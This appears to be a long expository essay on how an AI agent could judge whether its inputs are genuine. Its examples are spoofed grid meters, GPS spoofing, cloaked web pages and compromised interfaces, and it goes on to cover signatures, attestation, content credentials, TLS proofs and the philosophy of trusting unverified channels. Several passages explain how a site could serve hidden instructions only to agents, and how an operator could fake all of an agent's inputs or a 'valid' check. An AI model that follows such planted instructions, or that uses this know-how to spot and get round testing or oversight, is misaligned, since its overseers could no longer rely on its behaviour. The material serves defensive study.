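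Identifying which components an attacker controls is harder than detecting the attack. An attack is unidentifiable if an attack on a different set of components, no larger than the real one, could have produced the same readings. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that some attack on k components is unidentifiable exactly when some attack on at most 2k components is undetectable. In the grid example, two false meters can go undetected, so a single false meter can be impossible to identify.

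A monitor that also uses a model of how the system changes over time is harder to fool, because false readings must then also be consistent over time. Random test signals expose replays, but Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that if a linear system permits undetectable attacks, it still permits them when test signals are added. The covert attack on the freezer is an example. These results assume an attacker who knows everything about the system, so they show what is possible in the worst case.

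### Spoofed positions in the air

Several instruments on an aircraft can fail together. MDZ's *Tu avión se desvía 1.000 millas*, which carries BBC reporting, describes a British air force plane that took the UK defence secretary over Estonia in 2026. Its transponder suddenly reported that it was 300 km away, flying over a lake near St Petersburg at 11 km/h, because someone was transmitting signals that imitated those of GPS satellites. The crew navigated with an older, less precise system that runs alongside GPS.

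The crew could see without a second instrument that the position was wrong, because a plane can't jump 300 km in seconds. But they couldn't work out their actual position from the false reading. If a spoofer had shifted the position gradually, the readings would have looked plausible, and the crew could have noticed the error only by checking them against other instruments.

Such interference has become common. According to figures MDZ attributes to the consultancy SkAI Data Services, 5,381 flights in the Gulf reported GPS spoofing in March 2026, compared with 99 in February, before the war with Iran had properly begun. Cases in the Baltic region rose from 17,243 in 2024 to 59,447 in 2025. *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026) reports an estimate from SkAI's founder that GPS interference, including both jamming and spoofing, affects about 900 flights a day.

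An airliner has many instruments, but spoofing can affect several at once:

| Instrument | Where its information comes from | What spoofing can do |
|---|---|---|
| Map display | Satellite navigation | Show the plane miles from its real path |
| Terrain warning | Satellite position, among other inputs | Tell pilots to pull up at a safe altitude |
| Aircraft clock | Often satellite time | Show the wrong time |
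| Inertial system | Its own motion sensors, sometimes with satellite corrections | Introduce an error through the corrections |
| Ground beacons | Radio transmitters on the ground | Nothing directly |
| Pilot's watch | Its own mechanism | Nothing, unless it also sets itself by satellite |

IATA's *Safety Risk Assessment GNSS Interference* lists flight management, terrain warnings and the position reports that aircraft broadcast among the functions that rely on satellite navigation. If an aircraft's map and its broadcast position agree, that is no evidence against spoofing, because both may repeat the same false signal. *GPS Spoofing Crew Guidance* recommends comparing GPS with a watch and with ground beacons. It also warns that turning off the GPS input to the flight management system won't protect the terrain warning or the weather radar, which may receive GPS separately.

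Inertial systems estimate position from the plane's own movements, but their errors grow over time, and modern ones often use satellite positions to correct them. This makes them a less independent check on the satellite signal. *Space Tech* (2026) explains that a false position can enter the inertial estimate through these corrections and remain after the real signal returns. It also quotes a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warning about lingering effects on both the inertial position and the aircraft clock. According to AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release*, the FAA advises pilots to cross-check against sources that don't use satellites.

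Aircraft systems do some cross-checking automatically. In a presentation, Boeing (2026) notes that engineers designed these checks for signal failures and nobody has quantified how well they work against spoofing. A failed receiver usually produces missing or erratic data, but a spoofer may produce data that look normal.

False warnings also make true ones less useful. A pilot told Hunt that crews sometimes have to silence the terrain alarm, so they would not hear it if they really were too low. Independent channels can cost money to maintain. Finnair stopped flying to Tartu in Estonia for a month in 2024 while the airport improved the ground-based landing systems that pilots use when satellite navigation is unreliable.

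### Web pages as witnesses

A language-model agent may find a claim on forty websites that all took it from one press release or news agency story. The copying can also be circular. In 2009, someone added a false name, "Wilhelm", to the politician Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg's long list of first names on German Wikipedia. News outlets repeated it, and Wikipedia editors then cited one of those outlets as evidence that the name was real.

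Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared truths. Two pages can both give a freezer's correct temperature range because their writers consulted different reliable sources, but the writers are unlikely to invent the same wrong number independently. An agent can look for identical errors or unusual phrases, and for links to the same original. If it finds none, the pages might still be copies, because a careful writer or a language model can rephrase a text completely. Finding the earliest source and checking how its author got the information is usually better.

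A website can also show an agent content that it doesn't show people. A request for a web page usually names the program that sent it, and may come from a network address that belongs to a known AI company. Websites have long used such details to show search engines different pages from the ones people see. This practice is called *cloaking*, and Google's rules prohibit it. *A Whole New World* (Shaked Zychlinski, 2025) describes how a site could recognize AI agents and serve them a separate page with hidden instructions.

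If a site serves a false version of a page only to agents, its human readers can't notice the mistake, so the page's popularity is a weaker reason to trust it. An agent can request the page again with an ordinary browser from an unrelated network address and compare the results. The versions may differ for harmless reasons, because sites also adjust pages for a visitor's country, language or account. A second request through the same browsing tool may return the same false page. An archive's copy may also be false, since the site could recognize the archive's software too.

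### When every channel passes through one interface

A site that cloaks its pages controls only what it sends, so an agent can still check those pages against an unrelated site. Someone who controls the software that delivers all of the agent's inputs can alter anything the agent might use for that check. Many language-model agents receive web pages, messages, sensor readings and the time through one program, which writes each of them into the model's input as text.

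Suppose the freezer agent has three direct readings of the vaccine's temperature. One logger sends its readings over the clinic's network, another uses a mobile phone connection, and a nurse reads a glass thermometer and reports by the clinic's email. The agent accepts the majority reading.

| What the adversary controls | Readings the adversary can falsify | Can the agent rely on the majority? |
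|---|---|---|
| One logger's probe | 1 | Yes |
| The clinic's network and email | 2 | No |
| The software that writes the agent's input | 3 | No |

The number of independent sources therefore depends on the adversary. The agent has three if the adversary tampers with a probe, but only one if the adversary controls the interface. In the second case, the theorem about 2s sensors does not help, because removing even that one source leaves no readings.

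Drasar notes that extra sensors wouldn't expose an intruder who has taken over a machine's system calls, and that the same is true wherever software sensors ultimately get their data from a single source that an adversary can subvert. He also suggests that agents could share what they perceive, but another agent's message adds an independent source only if it arrives by a route the adversary doesn't control.

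Even a small chance of a compromised interface limits what agreement can show. Take the three sources from the start of this section, and suppose there is a 1% chance that someone controls the interface and would make all three report a failure whether or not there was one. The ratio becomes

(0.99 × 0.729 + 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.000729 + 0.01) ≈ 68,

compared with 1,000 for an interface that is certainly sound. More sources can't raise the ratio above 100, because the probability that all of them falsely report a failure is always at least 1%. The same limit applies to reports of reward from which an agent learns, if one program delivers them all.

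Comparing sources through a single interface can still expose a careless fake. Someone who simulates a freezer may forget to make its electricity use match its temperature, or may show a vaccine delivery on a day when the clinic's website says it was closed. Each additional source gives the adversary more data to keep consistent. But if the data are consistent, the agent is in the same position as the control centre that receives 4, 4 and 8.

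Asking for a new channel doesn't help the agent if the request goes through the same software. If it asks a technician to phone in a reading, the interface could fabricate both the call and the technician's words. Software that screens tool responses before the model reads them is also part of the interface. A robot with a separate thermometer wired directly to its controller would have a second channel that this adversary couldn't alter. If an agent receives only text from one program, a person in the cold store can compare the real temperature with the agent's input, but the agent will learn the result only if the interface passes it on.

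## Signatures, attestation and content that proves itself

Someone who controls the software between a freezer and an agent can rewrite any reading that passes through it. A *digital signature* makes such changes detectable. It uses two related numbers, a *private key* that the freezer's logger keeps secret and a *public key* that anyone may know. The logger can use the private key to compute a signature on any string of bytes. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but nobody knows a practical way to forge one on an ordinary computer without the private key.

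A signed reading takes four steps.

1. The agent picks an unpredictable random number n, known as a *nonce*, and sends it to the logger.
2. The logger takes a reading r, such as "-18.2 °C".
3. The logger computes the signature s = Sign(private key, n, r) and sends back r and s.
4. The agent computes Verify(public key, n, r, s) with a public key that it already holds.

The check succeeds only if someone used the matching private key to sign this exact nonce and reading. If only the logger has that key, the logger signed them after the agent chose the nonce. The agent can therefore rule out a recording of old signed messages without switching the compressor on and off.

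The nonce has to be long. If it had only 20 bits, someone who had access to the logger last week could have made the logger sign a reading with each of the 1,048,576 possible nonces. At 1,000 signatures per second, this would have taken about 17 minutes, and they could now answer the agent's challenge with the stored reading that has the matching nonce. *Warrant Certificate Authorities (WCA)* (Bondar, 2026), a draft proposal for signing the data that tools return to language-model agents, requires at least 16 random bytes. At the same speed, signing a reading with every nonce of that length would take about 10²⁸ years.

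In Bondar's design, the signature also covers the question, the time and the agent's identity. If it left out the question, someone could pass off a genuine answer about Freezer 1 as an answer about Freezer 2. Each field starts with its length, because otherwise "Freezer 1" followed by "2.5" would produce the same bytes as "Freezer 12" followed by ".5".

### What a valid signature leaves open

The nonce limits how early the logger can have signed a measurement, but not how early it took the measurement. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues point out that values can be much older than the signature on them. A device might save values when it starts up and sign them only once it has a network connection. The signer is then responsible for making sure the values are still fresh.

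A recent measurement can mislead too. If someone holds an ice pack against the probe while the vaccine warms, the logger correctly measures −18.2 °C at the probe and signs the result. The signature is valid, but the reading is wrong about the vaccine's temperature.

Here is how the signature check would turn out for the five freezer feeds, with the replay split in two:

| Feed | Does the signature check succeed? |
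|---|---|
| Live probe | Yes |
| Replay of old signed lines | No, because they contain old nonces |
| Replay through the probe's cable | Yes, because the logger signs whatever the cable delivers |
| Simulation | No, unless its operator has the private key or gave the agent a different public key |
| Wrong room | Yes, if someone swapped the probes or registered the wrong logger's key |
| Wrong scale | Yes if the logger signed only the number, no if it also signed "°F" |

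Signatures still make some attacks harder. The adversary in the covert attack, for example, could no longer alter the readings on the network and would have to tamper with the probe or the logger instead.

### Certificates

The agent also needs to know whose public key it has. A *certificate* is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named holder, such as a website. Usually an intermediate authority signs the website's certificate, and a root authority signs the intermediate authority's. To check this chain, a browser verifies each signature with the public key in the next certificate up. It also checks the names and dates, and may check whether an authority has revoked a certificate.

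The chain ends at a root certificate, which the root authority signs itself. That signature is no evidence of who the authority is, because anyone can create and sign a root certificate with any name on it. The browser accepts a root certificate only because its key is on a list that came with the software. A key on such a list is a *trust anchor*, something a check relies on without verifying.

Anyone who can edit the list can therefore impersonate any website. Some companies do this openly to inspect their employees' web traffic. They add their own root to every office computer, and a gateway then creates a certificate for each site an employee visits. The operator of a simulated internet could do the same to an agent.

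An authority on the list can also fail. In 2011, intruders at the Dutch authority DigiNotar issued a false certificate for Google's domains, and attackers used it to intercept traffic, mostly from people in Iran. Browser makers then removed DigiNotar from their lists.

Even a genuine certificate only identifies the site. Bondar notes that certificate authorities confirm who runs a server but do not evaluate the content of its pages.

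### Hardware that vouches for software

A logger with a genuine key could run altered software that invents readings. *Remote attestation* is a way for a device to prove to someone elsewhere which software it is running. Birkholz and colleagues describe a device that does this in layers:

1. Code in read-only memory *measures* the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system. In practice this usually means computing a hash, a short number that changes if the program changes.
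2. The bootloader measures the core of the operating system before starting it.
3. The device signs the measurements, and a separate verifier compares them with the values for approved software.
4. The verifier sends its result to whoever asked.

Nothing in the device measures the read-only code, so the manufacturer has to vouch for it. Birkholz and colleagues call such a component a *root of trust*. The verifier also needs the manufacturer's public key, which is another trust anchor.

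In the freezer example, attestation could expose the dishonest sensor that Satchidanandan and Kumar considered, if altered software makes it dishonest. It would not expose an ice pack or a replay through the probe's cable, because the logger would still be running the approved software. A manufacturer may also vouch for every logger of the same model, so the agent needs the key of the particular logger in its freezer.

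Someone with physical access to a device may be able to extract its key. In 2025, academic researchers demonstrated this on SGX, an Intel technology that runs programs in a protected area of the processor called an *enclave*. In an attack named WireTap, they attached a probe to a server's memory and recovered its attestation key. An attacker with such a key could falsely attest that approved software was running.

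### Content credentials and the photographed screen

Camera makers and news organizations use signatures to record where pictures come from. The main standard, *Content Credentials* (2026) from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), reached version 2.3 in January. A content credential contains assertions about a file, such as which program created or edited it, and a signature that covers them. One required assertion usually contains a hash of the file, so any later change to the file invalidates the credential. If someone makes a new picture from an old one, the new picture's credential can list the old picture as an "ingredient".

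Software that checks a credential looks for the signer's certificate authority on a trust list. According to C2PA (2025), a public conformance programme now manages that list, and a signer's certificate also records how well the signer's product protects the signing process. C2PA states that a credential shows whether the recorded history is well formed, free from tampering and from a trusted signer, but not whether it is true.

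If someone photographs a screen showing an AI-generated picture, a camera can sign the photograph and correctly record that it took it. Digital Camera World's *Real cameras can actually fight AI fakes using autofocus* describes how Sony responded by recording depth information from the camera's focusing system, which lets its validation software tell a flat screen or print from a scene with depth. PetaPixel's *Sony Is the First Camera Company to Verify Authenticity of Video Content* (2025) reports that Sony has extended its system to video.

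The depth check would not help much with a freezer. Suppose the agent receives signed photographs of the digital display on the freezer's door. Someone could tape a printed "-18.2" over the display, and the depth of the scene would barely change.

The camera's own features can also undermine its signature. In September 2025, Nikon revoked its C2PA certificates after a photographer used the multiple-exposure mode of a Nikon Z6III to get a credential for an image that the camera had not taken. Revocation stops people relying on the fakes, but it also casts doubt on honest photographs signed under the same certificates. Young (2026), in the Microsoft Research report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, suggests strengthening devices with secure enclaves. This would make the key and the signing software harder to attack, but it would not stop someone from getting a valid signature by photographing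 a screen.

A missing credential is weak evidence that a picture is fake, because many genuine pictures never had one and others lose theirs when someone edits or reposts them.

### Proving what a website sent

Browsers connect to most websites through a protocol called TLS. At the start of a connection, the website uses its private key to prove its identity, and the browser and website agree on shared secret keys. Both use these keys to encrypt and authenticate the data, which protects it from outsiders. But the browser's user can't prove to anyone else what the website sent, because the user also has access to the shared keys and could have made up the data.

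A language model that reads web pages is a third party to the connection with the website. The browsing software holds the shared keys, and the model receives only the text that the software passes on. Even if the connection was completely secure, the model has no proof of what came through it.

Several systems let a user prove to others what a website sent. Zhang, Cecchetti and colleagues, in *Town Crier*, use protected hardware for this.

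The program that fetches the page runs inside an SGX enclave. The processor measures the program and signs the measurement together with the enclave's public key. Anyone who accepts Intel's attestation can then check the enclave's signature on a statement that a particular website served certain data during a certain period.

Zhang, Maram and colleagues (2019), in *DECO*, avoid special hardware by bringing a verifier into the connection while it takes place:

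1. The user and the verifier jointly play the part of the browser, so that each holds only a share of the key that authenticates the website's data.
2. The website replies as usual and needs no changes.
3. The user commits to the reply, which fixes its content before the user knows the whole key.
4. The verifier reveals its share, and the user proves what the reply contained.

The user must commit before getting the whole key, because a user who already had it could forge a reply. The user can also reveal only part of the page, which could mislead. If a page lists Freezer 1 at −18.2 °C and Freezer 2 at −9.0 °C, the user could reveal only the first temperature and claim that it belongs to Freezer 2. DECO therefore requires the user to prove where the extract appears in the page.

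TLSNotary, an open-source project that began in 2014, also splits the keys. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* estimates that a user would have to upload about 39 megabytes to prove a 100-kilobyte reply. The software supports TLS 1.2, and PSE, the group that develops it, says work on the newer TLS 1.3 is on hold.

These proofs convince only people who trust the verifier. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) explains that a verifier could have helped the user invent the whole session. The verifier knows whether this happened, but nobody else can rule it out. Other people therefore have to rely on a *notary*, a verifier that signs a statement about the session for them. They can ask for statements from several independent notaries, so a dishonest user would have to corrupt more than one.

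### The oracle problem

Much of this work comes from people who build *smart contracts*, programs that run on a blockchain and carry out agreements automatically. A flight insurance contract, for example, could pay a passenger as soon as an airline cancels a flight. The computers that run the blockchain can all check the contract's arithmetic, but they can't tell from the blockchain whether the airline cancelled the flight. Someone has to report the cancellation, and the difficulty of making such reports trustworthy is called the *oracle problem*.

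Web-session proofs can show that an airline's website listed a flight as cancelled, but not that the flight was actually cancelled. Town Crier and DECO both assume that the website is honest. Town Crier can also take a majority vote among several websites, but this helps only if the websites are independent. TLSNotary's developers say that their protocol does not solve the oracle problem.

Bondar compares language-model agents to smart contracts, which also depend on outside data they can't check. His proposal certifies the organizations that supply data rather than the data itself, and sets aside the case where a certified source is wrong.

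He also describes how an agent could mislead itself. Suppose the freezer agent guesses that the vaccine is fine and writes this in the clinic's database. When it later queries the database, it gets the same claim back with a valid signature, so its own guess now looks like independent evidence. Bondar suggests giving agents read-only access to certified sources, or giving no weight to data that the same agent wrote.

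### When the agent reads "valid"

A language model usually has a tool check a signature, and the tool returns a word such as "valid". In Bondar's design, software outside the model checks each signature and blocks data that fail. This works well if the adversary is elsewhere on the network. But the word "valid" is itself an input to the model, so an adversary who controls the interface can write it next to any reading.

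In principle, the model could do the check in its own reasoning. In RSA, a common signature scheme, the public key consists of a large number N and usually the exponent 65,537. The verifier computes

s^65537 mod N

and compares the result with a padded hash of the message. If N has 617 digits, a typical length, this takes 17 multiplications of numbers of that size, each followed by a division by N. By the methods people learn at school, that is roughly 13 million single-digit multiplications, and one slip would make a genuine signature look false. The model would also have to compute the hash.

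The model needs a public key that the adversary didn't supply, and it may have memorized one in training. An adversary who controls only the interface can't change what the model learned earlier. If the model has memorized the logger's public key, sends its own nonce, and checks the signature itself, an operator without the private key couldn't invent a reading that passes the check.

The operator could still deliver an old answer from the logger by pausing the agent after it sends its challenge. An operator who controls the model's random choices could also run the agent once, collect the logger's answer, and later restart the agent from the same point so that it chooses the same nonce.

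A model is more likely to remember a certificate's *fingerprint*, a hash that identifies it, than a whole key. One model in the 2026 incidents compared a fingerprint with one it remembered. A match shows very little by itself, because certificates are public. Anyone can download a website's certificate and present a copy, or write its fingerprint into a tool's output.

The website must also prove that it holds the private key for its certificate. In TLS 1.3, it does this by signing a hash of the opening messages, which include a fresh random number from the browser. A simulated website that presented the real certificate could not produce this signature without the key. But the model gets the result of this check only through its browsing software, which could report a successful connection that never took place.

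A mismatch is also hard to interpret. Industry rules limit website certificates issued by public certificate authorities since March 2026 to 200 days, so the fingerprint a model remembers may be out of date. Root certificates often last for decades, so their fingerprints are more useful to remember, but they are just as easy to copy.

### Content that needs no provenance

For some claims, it doesn't matter who sent them. In 1876, Édouard Lucas showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime, but he didn't find its factors. Frank Nelson Cole published them in 1903:

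193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927.

Finding the factors took Cole a lot of work, but anyone can check them with a long multiplication. An agent that multiplies them correctly knows that the equation is true, even if it came from a spoofed email. The same applies to a short proof that the agent can follow step by step. For a proof too long to follow, the agent would need a proof-checking program, and would again be relying on the word "valid" in the output it reads.

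An agent can check a factorisation without knowing its provenance because everything that makes the equation true is in the equation. But a line giving a vaccine's temperature as "-18.2 °C" contains the same characters whether the vaccine is cold or warm, so any calculation on those characters gives the same result. To learn the temperature from the line, the agent has to know something about how the line was produced.

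A correct factorisation doesn't authenticate the rest of a message either. If an email contains Cole's factors and a freezer reading, the agent can confirm the factors, but doing so doesn't verify the reading.

### Numbers that nobody could have known earlier

A message can also contain evidence of its age. The first block of the Bitcoin blockchain includes a headline from *The Times* of 3 January 2009, which shows that the block's creator didn't finish it long before that date. A *public randomness beacon* allows more precise dating by publishing a new unpredictable number at regular intervals. NIST's beacon publishes one every minute. If a message contains the number from 14:05, nobody could have completed it before then.

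If the logger signs each reading together with the latest beacon number, many agents can check that the signature is fresh without each sending a nonce. Birkholz and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which a distributor regularly sends out identifiers for the current period. A trusted timestamp sets the opposite limit by showing that a file already existed at a certain time. Together, the two can show that someone completed a message between, say, 14:05 and 14:10.

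The agent has to know that the beacon number is genuine. Some beacons sign their numbers, so an agent that remembers the beacon's public key could in principle check one itself. From a genuine number, the agent could infer that the present is no earlier than the number's publication, but not how much later it is, because an operator could be feeding it last year's numbers.

A fresh number also doesn't make the rest of the message fresh. Anyone can add today's beacon number to last week's temperature, and a signature on the two together shows only that the signer combined them after the number came out. The beacon number can be checked because its publisher made it unpredictable and announced it to everyone, which nobody does for a vaccine's temperature.

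## Why every check rests on something unchecked

A second thermometer, a stopwatch or a remembered public key can help an agent decide whether to trust its freezer feed, but the agent can doubt each of these too. Ancient Greek sceptics used a similar argument against all claims to knowledge.

1. An agent should trust a channel only if it has verified that the channel is sound.
2. Verifying a channel takes evidence about it.
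3. That evidence reaches the agent through some channel, which the agent must also be able to trust.
4. No channel can provide the evidence for its own soundness, either directly or through other channels that depend on it.
5. The agent has a limited number of channels.

To verify the feed, the agent must already have verified a second channel, and to verify that one, a third. Because it has a finite number of channels, it must eventually rely on one it was trying to verify, which premise 4 forbids. It therefore can't verify any channel and should trust none of them. The agent can't avoid this problem with arithmetic, which lets it check Cole's factors but not whether a probe is in the right freezer.

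Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, describes the human version of this problem. Suppose someone wants to check a report of a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. They can look for themselves, set up a camera, or have another instrument read the photographs, but in the end somebody has to look at something. Alston calls a source of belief *basic* if every otherwise good argument for its reliability uses premises from that source. The senses seem to be basic for people, and incoming text seems to be basic for an agent that receives nothing else.

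Few philosophers accept the conclusion. Most who reply to the argument reject premise 1, but they disagree about what entitles an agent to trust a channel it hasn't verified.

### What a voltmeter reading depends on

Fred Dretske, who defined information by conditional probability, thought that a signal can inform us about its source without informing us about the channel. The needle of a voltmeter responds to the voltage, but its position also depends on the leads that connect the meter to the circuit and on the spring that holds the needle back. As long as the leads and the spring stay the same, only the voltage can change the reading, so the reading carries information about the voltage alone. Dretske called such fixed circumstances *channel conditions*. They must hold, but the person reading the meter doesn't have to know that they do.

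The freezer's cable and the logger's calibration are channel conditions for the agent. If these conditions really are fixed, the agent can learn the temperature from the line "-18.2 °C", but it can't learn from that line that the cable is sound.

Whether a signal is ambiguous depends on which conditions count as fixed. Dretske thought that a fault matters only if it could actually occur in the system, so just imagining one doesn't make the signal ambiguous. But if signals of the same kind have arrived in the past when the source was in a different state, the signal is ambiguous, even if the receiver doesn't know about those occasions. This is a problem for an agent whose developers test it on simulated freezers, because they have already sent it lines like "-18.2 °C" when there was no vaccine.

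Jäger (2004), in *Skepticism, Information, and Closure*, argues that Dretske can't separate source and channel in this way under his own definition. If the line gives the temperature a probability of 1, it also gives a probability of 1 to everything that follows from that temperature, including that no replay is hiding a warm vaccine. A defender can reply that, under the other half of the definition, a signal carries only what was not already certain. If the absence of a replay had a probability of 1 beforehand, the line carries no information about it. But then the agent has to treat a replay as impossible before anyone has checked.

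In *Probability and information*, Suppes objects to the probability of 1 itself, which he thinks belongs to an idealized world. A lower threshold would be more realistic, but the chance of a replay would then count against the signal again.

### Knowing without being able to show it

Dretske's view is a form of *externalism*, according to which a belief can be knowledge because of facts the believer is unaware of. The best-known form is *reliabilism*, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. An agent with a reliable feed could then know the vaccine's temperature even if it could never show the feed was reliable.

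Alston defends a similar position about perception. He considers the principle that people are justified in believing what appears to their senses unless they have an overriding reason not to. Some philosophers add that people must also be justified in believing that such appearances are reliable. Alston replies that if an appearance is not enough without that belief, then the two together should need a further belief that the combination is reliable, and so on without end. At some point a condition has to be enough simply because it holds, and he sees no reason why the appearance itself can't be that condition.

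Alston then asks whether people can use perception to support the reliability of perception. Suppose someone lists many perceptual beliefs, finds that 97% were true, and concludes that perception is reliable. The person had to rely on perception to find out which beliefs were true. Alston calls this *epistemic circularity*. It differs from logical circularity because the conclusion is not among the premises.

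Alston thinks an argument for the reliability of perception can justify its conclusion even if its premises come from perception. The premises support the conclusion, and they are justified if perceptual beliefs are justified without a prior argument for their reliability. The argument can't persuade anyone who doubts perception, though, because that person won't accept the premises. It also can't satisfy someone who insists on showing that every premise is justified, since the attempt soon requires the conclusion as a premise. Alston accepts that nobody can meet this demand for any belief. He denies that this matters for knowledge, because a person can be justified in believing something without having shown that they are.

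Michael Bergmann argued in *Epistemic Circularity: Malignant and Benign* (2004) that circular support for a source is harmless when the believer has no doubts about the source, and useless when they do. An agent that has never questioned its freezer feed could therefore rely on the feed's good record, but an agent that has begun to suspect a replay, and so needs to check, could not use that record to rule one out.

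### The driver who checks her fuel gauge by reading it

In *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000), Jonathan Vogel argued that reliabilism makes it too easy to learn that a source is reliable. His example is Roxanne, who has a reliable fuel gauge but no reason to think it is reliable, and no other way to tell how much fuel she has. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, and Barnett both discuss her reasoning:

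1. She sees that the gauge reads "full".
2. She believes, because of the gauge, that the tank is full.
3. She concludes that the gauge is right on this occasion.
4. She does the same every day, and after ten days the gauge has a perfect record.
5. She concludes that the gauge is reliable.

Her eyesight, the gauge and her reasoning are all reliable, so a reliabilist seems to have to accept that she now knows the gauge is reliable. But she hasn't checked the gauge against anything independent, and a gauge stuck on "full" would also have scored ten out of ten. This mistake is called *bootstrapping*. An agent would make the same mistake if it judged its feed by comparing each line with a temperature belief it got from that feed, and a replay would get a perfect score.

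Stewart Cohen showed that something similar can happen with a single observation. In his example, which McBride (2017) discusses in *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge*, Cohen is about to buy his son a red table. The son worries that it may be a white table under red lights. Cohen replies that the table looks red, so it is red, and so it isn't a white table under red lights. This shouldn't reassure anyone, because a white table under red lights would also look red.

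According to *Bootstrap and rollback* (Kallestrup 2012), Vogel and Cohen direct the objection at *basic knowledge*, which is knowledge from a reliable source that the person didn't already know to be reliable. Rejecting basic knowledge would stop the bootstrapping, but it would also bring back premise 1 and the regress. Most respondents therefore look for a fault in the reasoning.

Titelbaum describes Roxanne's procedure as a *no-lose investigation*, one that can support a claim but could never count against it. He argues that anyone who rules out such investigations without becoming a sceptic must give up either externalism or *closure*, the principle that people also know what they can see follows from what they know. Nozick's theory already gives up closure. Barnett thinks nobody may appeal to a questionable source about anything, so if the gauge was questionable, Roxanne was already wrong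 to rely on it for the fuel level.

*Proper bootstrapping* (2013) argues that modest restrictions on this type of reasoning are enough to save reliabilism. A natural restriction would be to require that the test could have failed. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* similarly distinguishes a crystal ball that confirms its own reliability from a witness who testifies at length. A listener can use the details of the testimony to assess the witness, because a dishonest or confused witness may contradict himself.

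This suggests that premise 4 is too strong. The power grid's meters could fail a consistency check that uses no outside help, and so could a freezer feed that reports several related quantities, so passing is some evidence that the feed is sound. But it is evidence only against fakes that were more likely to fail than a real freezer's feed, so it doesn't help rule out a perfect fake.

### Believing what appears

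In *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist* (2000), James Pryor rejects premise 1 without relying on reliability. He defends *dogmatism*, the view that when it perceptually seems to someone that there is a hand in front of them, they thereby have some justification for believing it. They don't need a prior reason to think they aren't dreaming or being deceived. Pryor calls this justification *immediate* because it doesn't rest on justification for any other belief.

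It is also defeasible, meaning that further evidence can remove it. If the words "you are a brain in a vat" appeared at the bottom of someone's field of vision, they would need an independent reason to dismiss the message before continuing to trust their eyes. The words "this is a test environment" in an agent's input might have the same effect, although a spoofer could also have written them.

White (2006), in *Problems for Dogmatism*, raises an objection based on probability. The hypothesis that the vaccine is warm and a fake feed is hiding this predicts an in-range reading, so by the Bayesian calculation for fake feeds, such a reading can't make the hypothesis less probable. But if the vaccine is cold, the hypothesis is false. After the reading, the agent therefore can't be more confident that the vaccine is cold than it was before the reading that no fake feed was hiding a warm vaccine.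 White concludes that an appearance justifies a belief only if the person has independent justification for rejecting the alternatives that would produce the same appearance.

Some defenders of immediate justification accept part of this. They say that seeing a hand justifies the belief that there is a hand, but that independent justification for ruling out deception was available before anyone looked. Others deny that ordinary probabilities correctly represent what an experience adds. The first reply seems more plausible for a freezer feed, where the agent can estimate how often feeds are false, but it doesn't explain where the independent justification comes from.

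Even if Pryor is right about hands, his view may not help an agent that reads a temperature. He uses a fuel gauge as an example of justification that is not immediate, because justification for believing that the car is out of fuel depends on justification for believing that the gauge reads "E". The line "-18.2 °C" is much more like the gauge than the hand. At most, the agent would have immediate justification for believing that it had received the line.

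### Trust without evidence

Crispin Wright accepts more of the sceptic's argument in *Warrant for Nothing (and Foundations for Free)?* (2004), where he uses the example of measuring a desk. His result, 1.75 metres, can't be better supported than the assumption that he used an accurate tape measure and read it correctly. Similarly, no test can show that he isn't dreaming unless he already has some warrant for thinking he didn't dream the test.

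Wright calls a proposition a *cornerstone* for an area of thought if, without a warrant for it, nobody could rationally claim a warrant for any belief in that area. "My senses are not systematically deceiving me" is a cornerstone for beliefs about one's surroundings. Wright points out that the sceptic's argument shows at most that nobody can get *evidence* for a cornerstone, which leaves open whether people have a different kind of warrant for it. He proposes that they do, and calls this warrant *entitlement*.

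One form, *entitlement of cognitive project*, covers what an inquiry has to take for granted. Roughly, a person may trust such a presupposition if they have no sufficient reason to think it false and any attempt to justify it would rely on further presuppositions that are no more secure. Wright (2014), in *On Epistemic Entitlement (II)*, quotes Wittgenstein's comparison of these presuppositions to the hinges that must stay in place for a door to turn.

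This may justify too much, a worry that Pedersen calls the *generality problem* in *Entitlements, good and bad*. Suppose a community has always used the stars to explain events and has no evidence that this doesn't work. Its astrologers could say that their inquiry presupposes the influence of the stars, just as other people's inquiries presuppose the reliability of the senses.

Another problem is that entitlement doesn't make a cornerstone any more likely to be true. Moretti and Wright (2022), in *Epistemic entitlement, epistemic risk and leaching*, examine the worry that the risk of a false cornerstone spreads to every belief that depends on it, and offer two responses. *On Epistemic Alchemy* raises nearly the opposite concern, that an entitlement could too easily be turned into a justified belief. Someone entitled to trust their senses without evidence could see a hand and then infer that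 their senses are not deceiving them, which is much the same as what Roxanne did.

In *Entitlement, value and rationality*, Pedersen (2009) considers whether trust might be a *dominant strategy*, one that does at least as well as any other however things turn out. People who trust their senses gain many true beliefs that others miss if the senses are sound, and distrust doesn't produce those beliefs even if the senses are completely unsound. This argument is based only on the true beliefs gained and leaves out the harm that false ones do. Trusting a particular feed is not a dominant strategy, because an agent that trusts a replayed feed may lose vaccine that a more suspicious agent would have saved.

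### Brains in vats and simulated worlds

Hilary Putnam tried to show that one global deception is not even a coherent worry. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), he imagined brains that had always lived in a vat, connected to a computer that gave them ordinary experiences. On the causal theory of reference, their word "vat" couldn't refer to real vats, because nothing connects their use of the word to vats in the right way. At most, it might refer to whatever in the program produces their experiences of vats. The argument then runs:

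1. If I have always been a brain in a vat, my sentence "I am a brain in a vat" doesn't mean that I am in a real vat. It means something about vats as they appear in the simulation, and it is false because I am not in one of those.
2. If I am not a brain in a vat, the sentence is false in its ordinary meaning.
3. The sentence is therefore false either way.

A common objection is that knowing a sentence is false is useful only to someone who knows what it means. A person who isn't sure whether they are in a vat may not be sure whether their word "vat" refers to vats or to parts of a program.

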